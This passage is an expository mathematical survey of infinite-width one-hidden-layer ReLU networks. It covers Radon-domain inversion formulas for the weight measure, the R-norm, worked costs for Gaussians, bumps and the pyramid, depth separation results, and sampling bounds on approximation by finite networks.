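We can derive this in a few lines. Let p(t) be the weight density of the neurons max(0, x − t), which are active to the right of t, and q(t) that of the neurons max(0, t − x), which are active to the left. Both kinds bend the graph at t by an amount equal to their weight, so f″ = p + q. Far to the right only the first kind is active, which gives f′(+∞) = ∫ p, and in the same way f′(−∞) = −∫ q. So f fixes the sum p + q at every point, but it fixes only the integral of the difference:

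∫ (p − q) dt = f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)

The cost per unit of t is |p| + |q|, which is the larger of |p + q| and |p − q|. Both expressions in the formula are therefore lower bounds. To reach the larger one, make p − q proportional to |f″| and choose the constant so that the integral comes out right. (If f is a straight line, then f″ = 0 and we can put p − q anywhere.)

This formula gives 2 for |x| and 1 for max(0, x). It also gives 2 for the function x, which has no crease, because a ReLU network has to represent it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). If the network has an unpenalized linear term, the slopes at infinity no longer matter and the formula reduces to ∫ |f″|.

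The cheapest weights need not be unique, even when nothing is free except the constant. Consider the function that is zero between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 1 away from that interval on both sides. It equals

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −1 − x)

and also

max(0, x + 1) + max(0, 1 − x) − 2

Both networks have the minimum cost of 2. Between −1 and 1, both neurons of the first network are off and both of the second are on. The function determines where its creases are and how sharply it bends at each one, but not on which side of a crease the corresponding neuron is active.

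### The inversion formula

In one dimension, f″ gives the weight at each crease. In d dimensions, the Laplacian replaces f″, but it sums the weights of many neurons at once, so we need the Radon transform to separate them. Ongie and colleagues begin with a network that has a free affine term and a weight measure with a smooth density α(w, b) that decays rapidly in b.

The first derivative of max(0, t) is a step, and the second derivative is a delta function, a unit mass at t = 0. Since w has length 1,

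Δ max(0, w·x − b) = δ(w·x − b)

which is a unit mass spread over the hyperplane w·x = b. The Laplacian of an affine function is zero. Applying Δ to the whole network therefore gives

Δf(x) = ∫ ∫ δ(w·x − b) α(w, b) db dw = ∫ α(w, w·x) dw = R∗α(x)

In words, the Laplacian of f at x is the total weight of all neurons whose crease passes through x.

It remains to undo the back-projection. R∗ destroys the odd part of α, so assume that α is even. The formula needed is

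φ = γ_d R (−Δ)^((d−1)/2) R∗φ

for even functions φ on the cylinder. If φ happens to be the Radon transform of a rapidly decaying function h, this is just the inversion formula for h with R applied to both sides. Most even φ are not of this kind. For example, the integral of Rh(w, b) over b is the integral of h over the whole space, so it is the same for every w, and an arbitrary φ need not have this property. Ongie and colleagues rely on a theorem that Solmon proved in 1987, which covers every smooth, even φ that decays rapidly together with its derivatives. In return, the function (−Δ)^((d−1)/2) R∗φ may decay only like |x|^(−d).

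Now put φ = α and replace R∗α by Δf:

α = γ_d R{(−Δ)^((d−1)/2) Δf} = −γ_d R{(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f}

By the slice theorem, taking the Laplacian of f before the Radon transform is the same as differentiating twice in the offset afterwards. If f is integrable and d is odd, the formula becomes

α(w, b) = (−1)^((d−1)/2) γ_d ∂_b^(d+1) Rf(w, b)

Two of the d + 1 derivatives undo the ReLU, and the other d − 1 undo the back-projection. For d = 1, the formula assigns ½f″ to each of the two directions, which is the even split p = q. For d = 3, it becomes α = −∂_b⁴ Rf/(8π²).

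In odd dimensions, α(w, b) depends only on the integrals of f over hyperplanes parallel to w·x = b and close to it, so a smooth f that vanishes outside a ball needs no neurons whose crease misses the ball. In even dimensions, (−Δ)^((d+1)/2) is a fractional power, so the filter is non-local and α is generally nonzero on some hyperplanes that miss the ball.

### The R-norm

The R-norm of f, written ‖f‖_R, is the least total variation with which an infinite-width ReLU network represents f when affine terms are free. For smooth f we can read it off the formula:

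‖f‖_R = γ_d ∫ ∫ |R{(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f}(w, b)| db dw

In odd dimensions, Ongie and colleagues prove this whenever f and its Laplacian of order (d+1)/2 are integrable. Finite ReLU networks don't meet this condition because they have creases. To cover these networks, they move all the operators from f to a test function.

The total variation of α is the largest value of ∫ ψ dα over functions ψ with values between −1 and 1. Insert the formula for α, then use the fact that R∗ is the adjoint of R and that powers of the Laplacian can switch sides in an integral:

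‖f‖_R = sup of −γ_d ∫ f(x) (−Δ)^((d+1)/2) R∗ψ(x) dx

where ψ runs over the smooth, rapidly decaying, even functions on the cylinder with |ψ| ≤ 1. No derivative of f appears any more. Suppose f is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. Then f grows at most like |x|, while the factor next to it decays like |x|^(−d−2), so the integral converges. If f is not Lipschitz, they set the R-norm to infinity. This excludes nothing of interest, because every network with finite total variation is Lipschitz.

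Ongie and colleagues prove that this supremum equals the least total variation for every f, smooth or not. The harder direction is to find a network given only that the supremum is finite. Finiteness makes the integral a bounded linear functional of ψ, so the Riesz representation theorem gives an even measure α with total variation ‖f‖_R. The network with weights α has the same Laplacian as f, so their difference is harmonic. The difference also grows at most linearly, so it must be affine. They also show that α is the only even measure that represents f up to an affine function.

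### A single neuron

Let f(x) = a·max(0, w_1·x − b_1) with a unit vector w_1. For any even ψ, move one Laplacian back onto f. Since Δf is a unit mass on the crease times a, what remains is an integral over that hyperplane, and Solmon's formula evaluates it:

−γ_d ∫ f (−Δ)^((d+1)/2) R∗ψ dx = a γ_d R{(−Δ)^((d−1)/2) R∗ψ}(w_1, b_1) = a ψ(w_1, b_1)

The largest value for |ψ| ≤ 1 is |a|, so the R-norm of a neuron is the size of its output weight. As for the measure itself, ψ takes the same value at (w_1, b_1) and (−w_1, −b_1), so

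a ψ(w_1, b_1) = ½a ψ(w_1, b_1) + ½a ψ(−w_1, −b_1)

The even measure that gives this result for all ψ has mass a/2 at each of the two points. The operator of He and Tian returns these half masses, and the free affine term accounts for the difference from the original neuron.

For k neurons whose creases lie on k different hyperplanes, the same calculation gives ‖f‖_R = |a_1| + … + |a_k|. Neurons that share a crease have to be added first. Take

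f(x) = 3 max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, 1 − x)

with one input. Its slope is 2 to the left of x = 1 and 3 to the right, so the bend is 1. The R-norm is 1 although the weights in this network add up to 5. The formula returns a mass of ½ for each direction, and a cheaper network for the same function is max(0, x − 1) with the affine term 2x − 2.

The formula loses the side of the crease because the Laplacian removes exactly the part of f that depends on it. That part comes from the odd part of the weight measure, in which the creases cancel in pairs. Ongie and colleagues compute that the odd part as a whole contributes the linear function v·x with

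v = ½ ∫ w dα_odd(w, b)

The odd part of the weight measure therefore affects f only through the d numbers in v, and possibly a constant. If the model has a free affine term, we cannot infer anything about the odd part even from these numbers.

He and Tian give the corresponding result for the activations max(0, t)^k/k!. Their operator turns one neuron into a mass of ½ at (w, b) and a mass of ½(−1)^(k+1) at (−w, −b). For k = 0, the step function, the second mass is negative, which agrees with the odd density in Ito's formula. The two masses together represent the original step minus the constant ½, so the operator recovers a step network up to a constant, but a ReLU network only up to a linear function.

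### Charging for the linear term

Many networks have no free linear term and must build it from neurons. Let G be the average of ∇f over a sphere of radius r, in the limit of large r. Ongie and colleagues prove that the least total variation without a free linear term lies between

max(‖f‖_R, 2|G|) and ‖f‖_R + 2|G|

For the lower bound, removing the free term can't reduce the minimum total variation needed to represent f, so that minimum is at least ‖f‖_R. A neuron with output weight a has gradient aw on one side of its crease and zero on the other, so it contributes aw/2 to G, and 2|G| is therefore at most the total variation. For the upper bound, we start from the even measure. Its neurons come in opposite pairs that contribute nothing to G, so the missing linear function is G·x. If u is the unit vector along G, this function equals |G| max(0, u·x) − |G| max(0, −u·x), which has total variation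 2|G|.

With one input, 2|G| is |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|, and the lower bound is the formula of Savarese and colleagues for the minimum total weight. In higher dimensions the minimum can be larger than this bound. Ongie and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = |x| + y, which has R-norm 2 and G = (0, 1), so the bounds are 2 and 4. The two neurons that make |x| have their crease along x = 0. Shifting weight from one to the other would add a slope in the x direction without increasing the total weight. But f has a slope in the y direction, which requires additional neurons with total weight at least 2, so the minimum for f is 4. By contrast, the minimum for |x| + x, which equals 2 max(0, x), is only 2.

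Penalizing the linear term therefore recovers some information about orientation. For a single ReLU neuron with a > 0, G = aw/2 and the total penalty is a, the lowest value that the bounds allow. The half-and-half version would also need a linear term, which would add to its penalty. But penalizing the linear term makes no difference for the function that is zero between −1 and 1, because it has G = 0.

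### The weights of a Gaussian

For f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) in three dimensions, the Radon transform is 2π exp(−b²/2) in every direction. Differentiate it four times in b and multiply by −1/(8π²):

α(w, b) = −(1/4π)(b⁴ − 6b² + 3) exp(−b²/2)

This density is the derivative in b of Ito's density for step neurons, because a ReLU is the integral of a step. We can check the density at the origin, where the neurons with b < 0 are active and each outputs −b. Integrating −b·α(w, b) over negative b gives 1/(4π), and integrating that over the sphere gives 1, which is f(0). The Gaussian needs no affine term.

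The area of the sphere, 4π, cancels the constant in front, so

‖f‖_R = ∫ |b⁴ − 6b² + 3| exp(−b²/2) db ≈ 7.02

The polynomial changes sign at |b| ≈ 0.74 and |b| ≈ 2.33, which divides the neurons into three bands:

| Distance of the crease from the origin | Sign of the weight | Total weight, in absolute value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| less than 0.74 | negative | 2.76 |
| 0.74 to 2.33 | positive | 3.51 |
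| more than 2.33 | negative | 0.75 |

In each direction, α is the second derivative of the profile p(t) = (1 − t²) exp(−t²/2)/(4π), so its sign gives the direction in which the profile curves. Negative weights near the centre bend the profile down from its peak. It falls below zero at |t| = 1 and reaches its lowest point at |t| ≈ 1.73, where positive weights are turning it upwards. The outer negative weights then level it off as it climbs back to zero. The positive and negative weights are equal in total magnitude, 3.51, as they must be for the slope of the profile to vanish at both ends.

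For a Gaussian with one input, the formula ∫ |f″| gives about 2.43, roughly a third of the earlier figure. Penalizing the linear term as well would change neither figure, because the gradient of a Gaussian vanishes at infinity.

But α isn't the only measure with the minimum cost. We can remove every neuron with b < 0, double the weight of every neuron with b > 0, and add the constant 1. This changes only the odd part of the measure, and the linear term that comes with it is zero because α is the same in every direction. The new network computes the same Gaussian at the same cost of 7.02, but every neuron is now off at the origin. Removing the neurons with b > 0 instead, doubling the weights of the others and adding −1 gives a third network, in which every neuron is on at the origin.

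The three networks have the same creases because the total weight on each hyperplane is the same in all of them, but they differ in which neurons respond near the peak.

### Functions that grow

Ongie and colleagues write the inversion with the Laplacian acting on f. Parhi and Nowak (2021) carry out the differentiation on the cylinder instead. As Unser describes their work, they treat the activation as an n-fold integrator, with ReLU as the case n = 2, and undo it with n derivatives in the offset. This brings in the theory of splines and covers a whole family of activations, and they use the resulting operator as a penalty for learning from data. In the notation of He and Tian, the operator for max(0, t)^k/k! is

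γ_d ∂_b^(k+1) Λ^(d−1) R

To apply it to a ReLU network, one has to extend R to generalised functions and determine on which spaces R∗ is still invertible. According to Unser, earlier work had overlooked the question of invertibility. He lists three spaces on which mathematicians already knew that R∗ is injective: the smooth, rapidly decaying even functions of Solmon's theorem, the bounded even functions that vanish for large |b|, and the even Lizorkin distributions.

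Lizorkin distributions are generalised functions that one tests only against functions orthogonal to every polynomial. The Radon transform is invertible on them without further conditions, but two functions that differ by a polynomial count as the same object. Unser gives three one-dimensional neurons as an example:

- max(0, x − t)
- ½|x − t|
- x + max(0, x − t)

The three functions are the same Lizorkin distribution, so a theorem that this distribution is optimal doesn't determine which of them to build. The usual convention of setting the polynomial to zero doesn't settle the choice either, because it isn't clear what the polynomial in a ReLU is. Unser argues that this ambiguity undermines some published conclusions about ReLU networks, including some of Parhi and Nowak's.

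Unser's repair has two parts. First, he identifies a broad family of spaces on the cylinder, including a space of measures, on which R∗ is invertible. He also gives conditions under which R∗ extends to a larger space, with the null space of R∗ as a separate, identifiable component. Second, to determine the polynomial, he constructs a smooth, rapidly decaying function κ whose Fourier transform equals 1 near zero. Integrating a polynomial against κ returns its constant term, and integrating it against the derivatives of κ returns the other coefficients, up to sign. The same integrals define a specific polynomial part for any f of moderate growth. For a ReLU neuron with offset zero, the linear part is exactly ½w·x, the difference between max(0, w·x) and ½|w·x|. He uses these tools to extend ridge functions to arbitrary generalised profiles and to clarify Parhi and Nowak's result on the optimality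 of ReLU networks.

Ongie and colleagues had already resolved this ambiguity for the R-norm. They use the bounded slope of f to rule out polynomials of degree two and higher, and the R-norm does not penalize the remaining affine term. All three neurons in Unser's example have R-norm 1. The polynomial matters for theorems about a specific function or architecture, particularly an architecture without an unpenalized linear term.

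### Dividing by the spectrum of the activation

Dus (2026), in *Linear Inversion and Radon Measure Representations for Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, takes a different route and considers only functions f that decay. No nonzero polynomial decays, so there is nothing to factor out. What remains is the activation, whose own Fourier transform is singular at frequency zero because the activation doesn't decay. Dus differentiates the activation m times, until this singularity disappears, and calls the Fourier transform of the result, ĝ(ω), the regularised spectrum. The weight density then has the Fourier transform in b

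γ_d (iω)^m |ω|^(d−1) f̂(ωw) / ĝ(ω)

For ReLU, m = 2 and ĝ = 1, which gives the formula of Ongie and colleagues again. The absolute value has ĝ = 2, so its weights are half the ReLU weights. A leaky ReLU, which has a small slope c for negative inputs instead of zero, has ĝ = 1 − c, so its weights are the ReLU weights divided by 1 − c. The method also covers the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve. Its ĝ varies with frequency.

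This approach doesn't cover sigmoids or smooth variants of ReLU. The regularised spectrum of the standard sigmoid is πω/sinh(πω), which decays exponentially. At ω = 5 it is about 0.000005, so dividing by it would amplify that frequency by a factor of roughly 200,000. The division still works for an extremely smooth target such as a Gaussian, whose own spectrum falls even faster, but it fails for most targets.

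For smooth, rapidly decaying f, Dus also finds how fast the density of the weights decays as |b| grows. In odd dimensions it decays faster than any inverse power of |b|. In even dimensions it generally decays only like |b|^(−m−d), which is 1/b⁴ for a ReLU network representing a Gaussian in the plane. His exact representation theorem for ReLU requires d ≥ 3 so that the density decays fast enough for the norms he uses, which penalize neurons with distant creases more heavily.

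If ĝ is even, the formula gives a measure with the smallest penalty in his class, which requires the weights to have a density over directions. The proof takes any measure that represents f and averages it with its reflection under (w, b) → (−w, −b), with a minus sign if m is odd. The average still represents f, its penalty is no larger than the original's, and its Fourier transform depends only on f. The resulting map from functions to weights is linear. For the ELU, ĝ is not even, so the averaging argument fails. The formula still gives weights that reproduce f, but finding those with the smallest penalty remains an optimisation problem.

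## Bumps, pyramids and functions of infinite cost

Some simple functions have an infinite R-norm, including one that a network with two hidden layers computes exactly with seven neurons.

### Narrow functions and rough functions

Shrink f towards the origin by a factor ε, so that f_ε(x) = f(x/ε). Each neuron in a network for f then becomes

max(0, w·x/ε − b) = (1/ε) max(0, w·x − εb)

The crease moves from distance |b| to ε|b|, and the output weight grows by a factor of 1/ε. Hence ‖f_ε‖_R = ‖f‖_R/ε, so shrinking the three-dimensional Gaussian to a tenth of its width raises its R-norm from 7.02 to 70.2.

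Ongie and colleagues consider this scaling law desirable for learning. If spikes had a low cost, the lowest-cost fit to a data set would be a spike at each data point. Spikes have a high cost because the inversion formula takes d + 1 derivatives. Shrinking f multiplies its hyperplane integrals by ε^(d−1), each derivative in the offset contributes a factor of 1/ε, and the final integral over offsets contributes a factor of ε, so the cost scales as 1/ε. With d derivatives, the cost would not depend on ε, and with fewer than d, it would go to zero as the spike narrows.

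Those derivatives also give a simple sufficient condition for finite cost. For any integrable h and any direction w, the integral of |Rh(w, b)| over b is at most ∫|h|. Apply this to h = (−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f and integrate over the sphere, whose area we call A_d:

‖f‖_R ≤ γ_d A_d ∫ |(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f(x)| dx

So in odd dimensions f has finite cost if it and its partial derivatives up to order d + 1 are integrable. Every smooth function that vanishes outside a ball meets this condition. The bound is not tight. For the three-dimensional Gaussian it gives 17.6, which is more than the function's actual cost. The condition also requires more derivatives as the dimension grows, from four for d = 3 to 102 for d = 101.

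### A bump in three dimensions

If f(x) = g(|x|), then Rf is the same in every direction. In three dimensions, polar coordinates within the plane give Rf(w, b) = 2π ∫ g(t) t dt, with t running from b to infinity. Four derivatives in b turn this into the weight density

α(w, b) = (b g‴(b) + 3g″(b)) / (4π)

for b > 0. The area of the sphere cancels the 4π, and negative offsets contribute as much as positive ones, so

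‖f‖_R = 2 ∫ |b g‴(b) + 3g″(b)| db, with b from 0 to infinity

The bump defined by g(r) = (1 − r²)² for r < 1 and zero beyond has g″ = 12r² − 4 and g‴ = 24r inside the unit ball, so the expression between the absolute value bars is 60b² − 12. It changes sign at b = 1/√5, and its absolute value integrates to 8 + 16/√5, about 15.2.

The boundary contributes as well. At r = 1 both g and its first derivative reach zero without a jump, but g″ drops from 8 to 0. The third derivative therefore contains a point mass of −8, which adds 8 to the integral. The total is

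‖f‖_R = 2(16 + 16/√5) ≈ 46.3

Ignoring the boundary gives a cost of 30.3, which is too low by 16. The 16 comes from neurons whose creases are tangent to the unit sphere, and without them the output would not be zero outside the ball. The function exp(−2|x|²) has the same height and the same curvature at the centre, but by the scaling law its cost is only 14.0.

This bump has finite cost even though it fails the sufficient condition above. Its Laplacian jumps at the unit sphere, so Δ²f is not integrable. Integrating over planes smooths out the jump, because a plane that barely cuts into the ball meets it in a very small disc.

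### Bumps in high dimension

For (1 − |x|²)^k in odd dimension d, the Radon transform is a multiple of (1 − b²)^(k+(d−1)/2). After d derivatives, it behaves like a multiple of (1 − b)^(k−(d+1)/2) near b = 1. The (d + 1)th and last derivative has finite total mass exactly when this exponent is not negative, so the cost is finite exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2. The bump with k = 2, which had cost 46.3 for d = 3, has infinite cost for d = 5.

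Ongie and colleagues also consider one family across dimensions, setting k = (d + 5)/2, and state that its cost lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5). Wojtowytsch (2022), in *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks*, points out that the proof of the lower bound wrongly assumes that if |φ| has integral 1 over the whole space, its integral over any hyperplane is at most 1. He believes the error also undermines the "only if" half of the condition on k, but that half follows from the Radon transform alone.

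The cost also still grows at order d². The (d+1)-th derivative of (1 − b²)^(d+2) is a multiple of (1 − b²)P′(b), where P is the Legendre polynomial of degree d + 2. Integrating the absolute value of this derivative gives a cost of 27.0 for d = 3, where the two bounds are 24 and 48, and roughly 1.1d² for large d.

Much cheaper bumps exist. Wojtowytsch looks for the cheapest function that equals 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. In three dimensions his solution is the average of h(w·x) over all directions w, where h is the piecewise linear profile

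- 1 − 3|t| for |t| ≤ ½
- |t| − 1 for ½ ≤ |t| ≤ 1
- 0 for |t| ≥ 1

The slope of h changes by 6 at the origin, by 4 at each of ±½ and by 1 at each of ±1, so the cost is 16. The resulting function is a cone, 1 − 3r/2, out to r = ½, and then (1 − r)²/(2r). Its neurons all have creases at distance 0, ½ or 1 from the origin. In any odd dimension d, the optimal creases lie at (d + 3)/2 different distances from the origin, and the minimum cost grows like 3.6d. He proves that no other radial function has as low a cost, but leaves open whether a non-radial one might.

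The low price depends on the sharp tip. If the function has to equal 1 on a whole ball of radius ε, the minimum cost in high dimensions is at least

ε²√d / (1 − ε²)^((d+1)/2)

For ε = ½ this grows by more than a third with every two added dimensions. With two hidden layers, the cost of such a plateau grows only like d^(1/3)/(1 − ε).

Even the cone max(0, 1 − |x|) has infinite cost for d ≥ 2, because its slope jumps on the unit sphere and a function of finite cost can have such jumps only along countably many flat pieces.

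### The pyramid

The pyramid is the function

f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x_1| − … − |x_d|)

The pyramid is easy to build with two hidden layers. The first has 2d neurons, max(0, x_i) and max(0, −x_i), whose sum is |x_1| + … + |x_d|, and the second has a single neuron. The pyramid's creases are all flat, so the objection to the cone does not apply. With one input, the pyramid is a hat whose slope changes by 1, −2 and 1, and a network with one hidden layer represents it at a cost of 4. For d ≥ 2, Ongie and colleagues use Fourier decay to show that the cost with one hidden layer is infinite.

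By the inversion formula and the slice theorem, the Fourier transform of α(w, b) in b is

γ_d |ω|^(d−1) × (the transform of Δf at the frequency ωw)

A finite amount of weight has a bounded Fourier transform. So if the neurons with direction w have finite weight, the Fourier transform of Δf must decay at least as fast as 1/|ω|^(d−1) along the ray in direction w.

Let d = 3 and w = (1, 0, 0). The Laplacian of the pyramid is zero except on the creases. One crease is the square |y| + |z| ≤ 1 in the plane x = 0. It has area 2, and the slope drops by 2 across it. Since w·x = 0 on the square, the wave exp(−iω w·x) equals 1 there, and the square contributes 2 × (−2) = −4 at every frequency. The other creases are not perpendicular to w, so their contributions oscillate and fade as ω grows. The transform of Δf therefore tends to −4 instead of decaying, and the transform of the weights grows like ω²/(2π²).

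A single direction has no area on the sphere, though, so a complete argument must include the neighbouring directions. At frequency ω, the directions within an angle K/ω of w cover an area of about πK²/ω², which cancels the growth. For large ω, their total contribution tends to a constant times the integral of |ŝ(u)| over |u| ≤ K, where ŝ is the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the function that is 1 on the square and 0 off it. That function jumps at the edge of the square, where the crease stops, so ŝ is not integrable and the contribution grows without bound as K increases. The total weight is therefore infinite.

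### Piecewise linear functions

Ongie and colleagues used the same method to show that other piecewise linear functions that vanish outside a bounded region have infinite cost. The method works whenever at least one boundary between pieces is parallel to none of the others, and a small perturbation gives any remaining function this property. They knew of no remaining function with finite cost. They conjectured that a continuous piecewise linear function has finite cost if and only if some finite network with one hidden layer computes it.

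The "if" half is immediate. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (McCarty, 2023) proved the "only if" half for functions with finitely many pieces. The proof works directly with the weight measure and needs no decay estimates.

We first move the weight at each (−w, −b) to (w, b), so that each hyperplane corresponds to one point. This changes f only by an affine function. We then split the measure into its point masses and an atomless remainder, in which no single hyperplane carries any weight. McCarty shows that f bends all along the hyperplane of a point mass, even if infinitely many other hyperplanes accumulate near it. These hyperplanes can therefore only run along boundaries between the pieces of f, so there are finitely many of them, and their neurons form a finite network. Subtracting this network from f leaves a piecewise linear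 function that comes from the atomless part alone. The theorem follows if that part is zero.

With one input, the change in slope between two points equals the total weight of the creases between them. The slope is constant within a piece, so every interval inside a piece has weight zero. The breakpoints also have weight zero because the measure is atomless.

In higher dimensions, McCarty considers f along vertical lines. Between two points on such a line, the vertical slope of f changes by the total weight of the hyperplanes that cross the segment, with each hyperplane's weight multiplied by the last coordinate of its w. Inside a piece this total is again zero. The difficulty arises where the line passes from one piece to the next, because an atomless measure, which gives no weight to any single hyperplane, can still give weight to the set of all hyperplanes through a point.

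To avoid this, McCarty chooses the vertical lines so that any d of them meet a given boundary hyperplane in points that do not all lie together on any other hyperplane. Each crossing point has a family of hyperplanes that pass through it. Any d of these families share only the boundary hyperplane, which has no weight, so at most countably many families can have positive weight. McCarty discards the corresponding lines, and the remaining ones are still dense.

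The last step is a Radon-type uniqueness theorem. A non-vertical hyperplane is determined by d − 1 slopes and a height, so it corresponds to a point in another d-dimensional space. The hyperplanes that pass above a given point of the original space form a half-space in the new one. Adding up the segments along each remaining line shows that the measure, weighted by the last coordinate of w, is zero on every half-space whose boundary has one of a dense set of directions. Such a measure is zero by the Cramér–Wold theorem, which uses the same slicing of the Fourier transform as Radon inversion. This leaves only vertical hyperplanes, for which the problem is the same with one fewer input, and induction completes the proof.

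In a finite network with one hidden layer, every crease that does not cancel runs along an entire hyperplane, so for d ≥ 2 the only piecewise linear function that has finite cost and vanishes outside a ball is zero. The theorem also helps identify a function's features. If a piecewise linear function has finite cost, every network of finite weight that computes it has the same finite set of creases once opposite neurons on the same hyperplane have been combined, so infinite width can add only pairs of neurons whose creases cancel.

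### How fast the weights diverge

One-hidden-layer ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, including the pyramid. But because the pyramid has infinite cost, the total variation of the networks' weight measures must grow without limit as the networks converge to it on the whole space. If it stayed bounded, a subsequence of the measures would have a limit that represents the pyramid at finite cost.

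For the pyramid in three dimensions, this growth is slow. If we round off the pyramid over a width h, its values change by an amount of order h. At an angle δ from the normal of a crease, the weight per unit area of the sphere is of order 1/δ² for δ down to about h, apart from a factor that becomes large where the tilt from the normal is perpendicular to an edge. The 1/δ² growth and this factor each contribute a logarithmic factor to the integral over the sphere, so the cost is at most a constant multiple of (log 1/h)².

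Other functions are far worse. For targets on the unit ball with s derivatives (s can be fractional), *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) quotes a result of Yang and Zhou. If s < (d + 3)/2, a network with N neurons achieves an error of order N^(−s/d) with a total weight of order N^((d+3−2s)/(2d)). Eliminating N shows that an error η requires a weight of order

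η^(−(d+3−2s)/(2s))

For functions with bounded slope, s = 1 and the exponent is −(d + 1)/2. Reducing the error tenfold then multiplies the weight by 100 for d = 3 and by 100,000 for d = 9. If s > (d + 3)/2, the weight can stay fixed while the error tends to zero. According to *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks* (2023), the rate for s < (d + 3)/2 is optimal in the weight as well as in the number of neurons. Extra width cannot make up for too little weight, because a bound on the weights limits how well a network of any width can fit random signs. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (2022) derives lower bounds on the error from this limit.

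### Depth and weight at a fixed accuracy

The pyramid shows a gap between one and two hidden layers only if the network has to match it exactly. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) examines how the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy grows with dimension. The inputs are pairs of unit vectors in d dimensions, and the target is a sawtooth function of their inner product with about 3d teeth. Two hidden layers can approximate it with a cost polynomial in d, because the first can approximate the inner product and the second can compute the sawtooth. With one hidden layer, even constant accuracy requires a cost exponential in d. The proof uses the fact that a low-cost network can be approximated by a narrow one, together with Daniely's 2017 result that narrow networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate functions of this kind.

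The difference carries over to learning. With one hidden layer and fewer than exponentially many samples, a learner that penalises weights can fit every sample with a network whose penalty is much lower than that of any good approximation to the target. It therefore selects that network and generalises badly. With two hidden layers, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² samples are enough for a squared error of ε. Parkinson and colleagues also prove that if polynomially many samples are enough with one hidden layer, polynomially many are enough with two, because the extra layer can pass its inputs on.

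Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, prove a depth separation for the function sin(4π√d |x|²) with standard Gaussian inputs, and have checked all their results in the proof assistant Lean. If a sum of r ridge functions, each with root mean square at most M, approximates this function to within a small constant error, then rM must be at least a constant times 2^(d/4). A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with polynomial width and modest weights.

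The theorem is stated as a lower bound on width, but it also implies a lower bound on weight. Splitting a neuron into identical copies lowers M and raises r in proportion, so the theorem in effect bounds the sum of the sizes of the ridge functions. A ReLU neuron with a unit direction, minus its value at the origin, has root mean square at most 1. The total variation of a one-hidden-layer network must therefore be at least of order 2^(d/4), even at infinite width.

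Both targets oscillate faster as d grows. At the typical distance √d from the origin, the slope of the sine function reaches about 25d. Parkinson and colleagues describe proving a separation at fixed accuracy with bounded slope as an unsolved problem. Wojtowytsch's plateau has a bounded slope and an exponential cost. However, his lower bound applies to functions that equal exactly 1 on the inner ball and exactly 0 outside the outer ball, so it does not settle the question for approximations.

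## How many neurons a Radon-domain bound buys

The depth separation of Parkinson and colleagues uses the fact that a narrow network can approximate any infinite-width network whose weights have a small norm. The standard proof picks the narrow network's neurons at random.

### Sampling from the weight measure

On the unit ball, neurons with |b| > 1 are zero or affine, so we can move them into a free affine term. What is left is

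f(x) = ∫ max(0, w·x − b) dα(w, b)

with all offsets between −1 and 1. Let V be the total variation of α. Draw n pairs (w_i, b_i) independently, with probability proportional to |α|, and give each neuron the output weight V/n or −V/n, depending on the sign of α at that point. Each term of this network has expected value f(x)/n, so the network equals f on average. The draws are independent, so their variances add. Averaged over the ball, the expected squared error is

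(V²A − B)/n

where A is the mean square of a randomly drawn neuron and B is the mean square of f. A neuron never exceeds 2 on the ball, so A is at most 4 and the root-mean-square error is at most 2V/√n. At least one draw does as well as the average, so a network with n neurons and this error exists. The dimension enters only through V. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, credit the argument to Maurey and its first use for neural networks to Barron.

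For the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2) in three dimensions, keeping only offsets with |b| ≤ 1 lowers the total weight from 7.02 to V = 3.09. With the density α found earlier, the expected squared error is 1.59/n for n neurons. The Gaussian varies little on the unit ball, from 1 at the centre to 0.61 at the edge, so the constant 0.75 approximates it with a mean-square error of 0.01. The sampled network needs about 160 neurons to beat that constant, and about 16,000 for a root-mean-square error of 0.01. Refitting the output weights by least squares would lower the error, but the bound does not include this improvement.

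The figure 3.09 is an example of a norm that Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh (2021), in *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks*, define for functions on a bounded open set. It is the R-norm restricted to hyperplanes that meet the set. (On such a set several even measures can give the same function, unlike on the whole space.) They use it to sharpen older sampling bounds by Barron and Breiman, which depend on

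C_f = (2π)^(−d) ∫ |ξ|² |f̂(ξ)| dξ

A wave of frequency ξ and amplitude 1 has restricted norm at most 2|ξ|² on the unit ball, so the restricted norm of f is at most 2C_f. For the Gaussian, C_f = 3, and Breiman's bound on the mean-square error is 144/n, about 90 times the value computed above. If C_f is finite, f has continuous second derivatives, so C_f is infinite for any function with a crease. Breiman's bound is therefore useless for a single ReLU neuron, whereas the neuron's restricted norm is finite and equal to the size of its output weight.

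### Nearby neurons are nearly the same

Drawing neurons independently is inefficient because some nearly coincide while other parts of the cylinder get none. Siegel and Xu reduce this inefficiency for the ReLU^k activations max(0, t)^k, where k = 1 is the ordinary ReLU and k = 0 is the step function. Their construction works on the pairs (w, b) with bounded offset, which form a d-dimensional set.

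1. Divide this set into n cells of diameter about h = n^(−1/d).
2. In each cell, fix a few neurons and approximate every other neuron in the cell by polynomial interpolation in (w, b). For ReLU, d + 1 neurons per cell are enough.
3. Sample only the interpolation errors.

The gain depends on how smoothly a neuron changes with its parameters. Differentiating max(0, w·x − b)^k a total of k times in w and b leaves a step function times a polynomial in x. If we move the parameters of a step function by h, its value changes only on a thin strip or wedge with a volume of order h. The root-mean-square change is therefore of order √h, and the neuron has k + ½ derivatives in its parameters. The interpolation errors are then of order h^(k+1/2) = n^(−(2k+1)/(2d)), and sampling them contributes another factor n^(−1/2). The total error is of order

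n^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d))

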